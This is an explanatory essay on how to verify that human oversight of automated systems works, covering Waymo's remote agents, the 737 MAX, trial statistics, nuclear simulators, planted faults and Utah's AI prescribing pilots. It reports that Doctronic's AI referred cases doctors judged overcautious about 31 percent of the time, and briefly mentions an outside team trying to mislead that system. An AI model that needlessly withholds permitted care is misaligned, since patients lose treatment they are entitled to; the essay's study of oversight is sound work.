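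The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around school hours, but the company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, objects that Waymo kept driving after two failed fixes, when it could have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided the buses' stops. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He proposes something like a points system for licences, under which a company would have to take its cars off the road after repeated dangerous violations. He wrote before the NTSB disclosed the agent's part in the January case, and a purely technical fix could have missed the agent's part.

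On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Austin school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools have documented six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator kept the incident total confidential in its filing and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

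A query is a request for information, so it doesn't establish that the fix failed. Among other things, the regulator wants to find out what caused the later incidents. If many of them began with an agent's answer, Waymo would have to change how it trains agents or what it asks them, as well as its software. The NTSB has not published a probable cause for the January incident.

### New rules in California

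California has moved faster than the federal government, finalising new Department of Motor Vehicles rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing and training standards for remote staff, mandatory reports of immobilised vehicles, and a power to limit a company's fleet size. According to Sierra Daily News, emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

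A separate state law gave companies until the same date to set up a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but the law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a remote agent. A company could therefore comply by moving agents from helping cars to answering phones.

The Public Utilities Commission has its own rules for robotaxi services, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) confirms that the DMV's changes do not alter them. In the commission's current proceeding, San Francisco has proposed that companies write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city and share data on where and how long their cars stop. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding should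 address. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released it three weeks later.

San Francisco's proposal is modest, since power cuts and earthquakes are foreseeable there. The DMV's power to limit fleets could address the queue more directly, because the department could cap the number of cars in a city based on how many requests the company can answer in an emergency. To set that cap, it would need the request rates that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

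## How to verify that human oversight works

With those request rates, the department could work out how many agents a fleet needs, but not how often their answers are right. Regulators have often assumed that the person will respond correctly. For example, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX partly on the assumption that pilots would act promptly if a flight control malfunctioned.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

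On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to flip two cutout switches.

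On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a similar fault apparently did flip the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. Based on the flight data, the switches appear to have been back on about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

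Boeing classed an unintended MCAS push as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". That grade determined how much protection the design needed, and it depended on assumptions about the pilots. Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, re-trim the aircraft at once, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for such failures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

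When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, its engineers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. On the real flights, the same bad reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to work out which of several procedures came first, a task the simulator test didn't include.

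The crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, as quoted by Flight Safety Foundation. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. That captain used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return, then switched them off again and flew on with manual trim. The right response was therefore possible, but even this crew didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to reject the assumption that trained pilots will respond immediately.

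The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every alert that accompanies a failure affects the pilots' response, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA notify foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it recommended that the FAA develop design standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem, and require such systems to be installed. HeraldNet reports a further suggestion that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

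The recommendation on methods was overdue. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019, the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but noted that certification still didn't require them. Neogi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the industry still had no well-established common practice.

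### What a clean run of trials supports

Suppose engineers run n trials and the person never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. For more than a few dozen trials, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

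| Trials with no failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

One failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. A company that wants to show that oversight works at least 99 percent of the time therefore needs about 470 trials instead of 300 if it sees one failure. It also has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a company that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes succeed by luck.

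The trials must also be independent. Twenty operators who each face 15 hazards produce 300 trials but are a sample of only 20 people. Suppose one in 20 of all operators freezes every time and the rest always succeed. There is then a 36 percent chance that the group includes nobody who freezes, in which case the company would record 300 successes and claim a 99 percent success rate, although the true rate is 95 percent.

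The trials also have to resemble the real task. A thousand successful runs in Boeing's simulator would have shown only that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser by itself, not that they could handle it along with a stick shaker and conflicting speed readings.

These numbers are manageable for the modest credit that safety regulators give an operator. British advice for chemical plants assumes one failure in ten, and 29 clean trials would support that. But *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021), a Caltech paper on robots that predict where the people around them will go, argues that a safety guarantee needs a failure probability below 1 in 100 million. Almost all earlier methods dealt only with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or higher. In tests on recorded driving and synthetic data, the current models made inaccurate assumptions about human behaviour,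 needed an infeasible amount of data, or both.

By the rule of three, a direct test would need 300 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. At ten minutes per trial, one simulator running continuously would need about 5,700 years.

A safety case can split the burden of proof between the machine and the person. If the machine fails once in a million demands and the person catches 99 of every 100 failures, both fail in 1 in 100 million demands. About 300 trials in which the person catches every failure would support the 99% catch rate, provided the trials use the kinds of mistake the machine makes. This makes the person's role practical to test, but the machine would still need about 3 million trials without a failure.

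### Estimating human error on paper

Human reliability analysis estimates in advance how often people will fail at a task. The analyst divides the task into steps, gives each a basic error rate and adjusts that rate for the working conditions. SPAR-H, a method developed for American nuclear regulators, starts at one error in 100 for a diagnosis and one in 1,000 for an action. Poor displays multiply the diagnosis rate by 10, and high stress doubles it.

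If operators misdiagnose 1 percent of cases under normal conditions, and a poor display multiplies that rate by 10 and high stress by 2, the estimated rate for a remote operator facing both is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 20 percent. If a second analyst judged the same display to be adequate, the estimate would fall to 2 percent. Researchers compared such estimates with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and found that analysts who used the same method sometimes reached quite different results.

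THERP, an older method, has a useful rule for estimating how often a second person will miss the first person's errors. If each person misses 10 percent of hazards when working alone and the dependence between them is high, the rule gives the checker a miss rate of (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55 percent, for the first person's errors. With low dependence, the rate would be about 15 percent. If a second Waymo agent had checked the Austin school bus using the same video, an analyst would probably have had to assume considerable dependence between the two agents.

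This kind of analysis is useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them, since it shows whether the display or the time limit contributes more to the risk. It can't establish a failure rate in service, because the basic rates describe trained staff at industrial plants and nobody has shown that they apply to people who supervise robots on pavements.

### Driver trials

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to grade how easily a driver could prevent harm after a fault. A fault is in class C1 if at least 99 percent of drivers should be able to prevent harm, C2 if at least 90 percent should, and C3 if it is harder to control than that. The manufacturer can use a less reliable part when the fault is easier to control. For a fault that could kill someone and might occur in everyday driving, C3 requires the strictest integrity level, ASIL D, while C2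 requires ASIL C and C1 requires ASIL B.

The standard's guidance accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as evidence for C2, but that result supports a success rate of only about 85 percent, and the class requires 90. Testing nine more drivers would be enough to support 90 percent if they all coped. For C1, the guidance says that a trial may not be feasible because it would need so many people, so engineers rely mainly on judgement, and the most optimistic claim about drivers tends to have the least experimental support.

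A 20-driver trial is also likely to fail a good design. If 95 percent of drivers could control the fault, all 20 would succeed only 36 percent of the time. This tempts a manufacturer to repeat the trial. A car that only 90 percent of drivers could control has a 12 percent chance of passing a single trial, but nearly a 50 percent chance of passing at least one of five. An assessor should therefore ask to see every trial, including the failed ones.

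### Crews in a nuclear simulator

Nuclear regulators use a broader test called integrated system validation. Before a new control room goes into service, real crews work through normal operation and serious faults in a full simulator, with the final displays, alarms, procedures and staffing. Assessors set the pass criteria in advance. They simulate the fault itself, so the crew has to deal with all the alarms it triggers. Boeing's tests left those alarms out.

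Simulator trials with operating crews have already helped to settle how many people one crew needs to run many machines. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which a single control room runs up to 12 small reactors. The usual US staffing rules did not cover this arrangement, so NuScale used such trials to justify the size of its crew.

Such trials involve few crews, though. If eight crews all handle a fault correctly, the result rules out only failure rates above 31 percent. Giving each crew ten faults covers more situations, but it isn't equivalent to testing 80 crews. A pass means that the assessors found no serious flaw in the situations they chose. Even a small trial is valuable, because the first crew to encounter a confusing alarm often makes a mistake, and the designers can then fix the alarm.

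A robotaxi company could similarly test its remote staff by replaying the requests from San Francisco's blackout to a normal evening shift and measuring how long the cars waited. A simulator should reproduce this kind of emergency well, because the company has a record of each request and when it was sent.

### Formal models of the operator

A program can check every sequence of events in a mathematical model, including ones that no test crew would happen to try. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used this approach in 2002 on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In a known incident, pilots had set the autopilot to level off at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft neared that altitude, a pilot adjusted the rate of climb, which silently cancelled the instruction to level off, and the aircraft kept climbing. Rushby modelled the autopilot alongside a simple version of what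 a pilot would expect it to do, and a program found the mismatch between the two.

This works well for finding confusion about what a machine is doing. It is less useful for estimating how often a person will be late, tired or wrong, because the engineer has to supply those facts. If Boeing's four assumptions had been premises in such a model, the program could have proved that a faulty MCAS was controllable.

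Engineers also struggle to translate a broad goal into something they can prove. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research proposal from the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that no current method links the safety properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for teams of people and machines. For example, engineers can prove that a stop command reaches the motor within 0.2 seconds, but this covers only a small part of the goal that the operator will prevent collisions.

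### Planting faults in normal work

Airport security can measure screeners' attention with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports or misses it, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The employer gets a detection rate for each screener under ordinary working conditions.

The planted images may also improve detection, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Planting threats regularly makes targets less rare and provides the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers keep up their performance.

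Anthropic used the same idea in an experiment in which testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A delivery company could apply it by showing operators a false proposal, such as a detour through an open trench, while the robot stands still and does not act on any approval. If ten operators each saw one false proposal per shift, the company would have 300 results after 30 shifts. Thirty misses would put the true miss rate between about 7 and 14 percent.

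Testing operators with obvious faults overstates how well they catch real ones. The best test faults are probably the robot's own past mistakes, replayed as they originally appeared. If operators miss 10 percent of invented hazards but 50 percent of replayed ones, the safety case should assume they miss 50 percent.

Planted faults test only the part of the job where they are planted. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches by hand, so a good score on planted X-ray images would not have revealed these failures. Operators may also learn to recognise planted cases, and a library of planted cases can't include a hazard that nobody has seen.

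### Overrides and near misses

Companies already record how often people overrule their machines, but this figure doesn't show how many mistakes people miss. An operator who overrides 2 decisions in 1,000 may have caught both of the machine's mistakes, or only 2 of 20. An auditor therefore has to examine the decisions the operator approved as well.

Suppose an operator flags 40 real problems in a month. An auditor reviews the same recordings without seeing the operator's decisions and flags 30, of which the operator had caught 20, or two-thirds. If the operator caught the same share of all problems, there were about 60 in total, and both people missed about 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same things, which could easily happen with a tarpaulin that looks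 like pavement.

Near misses supply more data than accidents because they happen more often, and they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test. After a near miss on the Lion Air flight before the crash, the captain told an engineer about speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB's summary of that conversation doesn't mention the repeated nose-down movements. A near miss helps only if the person reporting it describes the important part and someone with authority to ground the machine understands it.

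Whether people report mistakes also depends on how they expect their employer to react. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, partly because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them. If the number of reports doubles, safety may have worsened or people may have become more honest, so a regulator should not treat the count as an error rate.

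### Surprise and rare events

People who know they are in a test expect something to happen. Marc Green, a psychologist who reviewed studies of braking in 2000, estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 12 metres in the extra time. A given hazard can surprise each driver only once, so a trial of 300 surprises needs 300 drivers rather than 20 drivers tested 15 times each.

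In a study published in 2013, Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures that were presented as they had been in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Passing a routine check is therefore weak evidence that a pilot will handle an unexpected event well, even one the pilot has practised many times.

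Very rare events are even harder to test. If robots meet a certain hazard once every 100,000 trips, an assessor would need about 2.9 million trips to watch operators handle it 29 times. The assessor can stage the hazard instead of waiting for it, but only if someone already knows about it. Outsiders can help by inventing situations that the designers would not, though they would still miss some hazards. A company should keep some of the outsiders' scenarios secret until the test.

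Organisations accept this gap for people more readily than for machines. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes how the US Navy certifies an aircraft through engineering analysis but qualifies its pilots largely on a commanding officer's trust in their judgement under abnormal conditions. The thesis also analyses flight tests in which an autonomous aircraft completed a pilot's task in controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated. The failure is a good reason to want a pilot in such conditions, but the tests don't show how often a pilot would have succeeded.

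### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing human oversight in real use by reducing it in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

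Two other companies are piloting systems that renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce sets numerical targets for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* outlines the stages of the pilot run by Doctronic, whose system covers nearly 200 common drugs.

| Company | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
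| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with more than 99% agreement, then a monthly sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | A random sample of about 10% |

If doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent. After 500 cases without an error, that bound falls to about 0.6 percent. This is reasonable evidence for a skin cream, since a doctor who spots a poor choice the next day can usually correct it before it does much harm. It would be far too weak for a drug that could kill, and the bound is still about 600,000 times higher than the Caltech paper's 1 in 100 million.

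A pilot with no disagreements also seems unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4 percent, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is less than 2 percent. With four disagreements, the bound would be about 9 percent instead of 3. Many disagreements may be about taste, so the pilot needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which ones count as errors.

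Legion's targets are clearer, but it can pass with up to 4 disagreements in its first 250 cases. At that limit, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. It can have up to 9 in the next 1,000 cases, which would mean a true rate of up to about 1.6 percent. Doctronic's separate count for each class of drug is a good idea, because a good record with blood pressure tablets shows little about antidepressants.

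The larger problem is that all these figures assume the doctors are right. If doctors catch only half of the system's errors, finding none in 100 cases supports an upper bound of 6 percent on the error rate, not 3 percent. This is realistic, because even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment often gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion. The pilots can show that the system is safe if its reviewers are reliable, but they don't measure how reliable the reviewers are.

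Ordinary cases also contain too few errors to show how reliably reviewers catch them. At an error rate of 0.6 percent, 500 patients would produce about three errors. Estimating a doctor's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes up to about 100 errors, which would require more than 16,000 patients. Nolla could get an estimate much faster by adding 100 deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue, while blocking them from reaching a pharmacy.

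### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's results show that the measured rate of agreement with an AI system depends on who checks its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the company's own doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

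The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only cases the first doctor had not approved. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might find errors the first missed. The state has begun an independent review, which could do this.

The system referred the other 28 percent of cases to doctors, who judged 31 percent of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may well help patients, but the earlier results would be from a different system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny.

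The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents but said it was too early for firm conclusions. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. Four months later, Doctronic was still in the first stage, with doctors approving everything. The delay is encouraging because a staged release protects patients only if a company can stay at a stage longer than it would like.

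### Staged release and continuous assurance

Staged release replaces a single certification decision with a series of smaller ones. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing medical AI against a common standard, much as states license clinicians. Staged release should be familiar to hospitals because junior doctors already gain independence gradually. But a hospital that watches a junior doctor treat 500 patients also knows a lot about how people learn and fail. It has no such background knowledge about a new AI system.

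Road regulators are also asking for several kinds of evidence. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the UN has adopted its broad regulation for automated driving as Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506, published in 2026, gives them a way to show this for simulations by assessing how well a simulation performs, how its developers built it and how they use it.

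The same discipline would help with simulated operators. A road simulator could reproduce a car's braking exactly but still model the driver as always responding in one second.

Problems become harder to see once doctors stop checking every case. If they review 10 percent of prescriptions, a single dangerous one has a 90 percent chance of escaping review. Sampling works better for detecting changes that affect many patients. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 5 percent and a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is 64 percent in the first week and 95 percent within three weeks. During those three weeks, a service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a week would issue about 150 bad ones.

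A town with delivery robots could use similar stages. Operators might approve every detour at first, then only those near roads, with the town moving to the next stage after an agreed number of clean cases. The town should restart the count after a major software update and keep planting false proposals for as long as the safety case relies on operators. It would also help to collect complaints from pedestrians, who see things that the robot and its operator don't.

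The town also needs to be able to restore human review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Utah end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason, and requires monthly reports of how often doctors agree with the system's approvals and refusals. Restoring human review is easy in the first months, while the reviewers are still employed and in practice. Two years later, a company may have dismissed most of them, and the rest may have lost some of their skill, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors seem to have done. To keep the option open, the town would have to keep paying enough reviewers to stay in practice.
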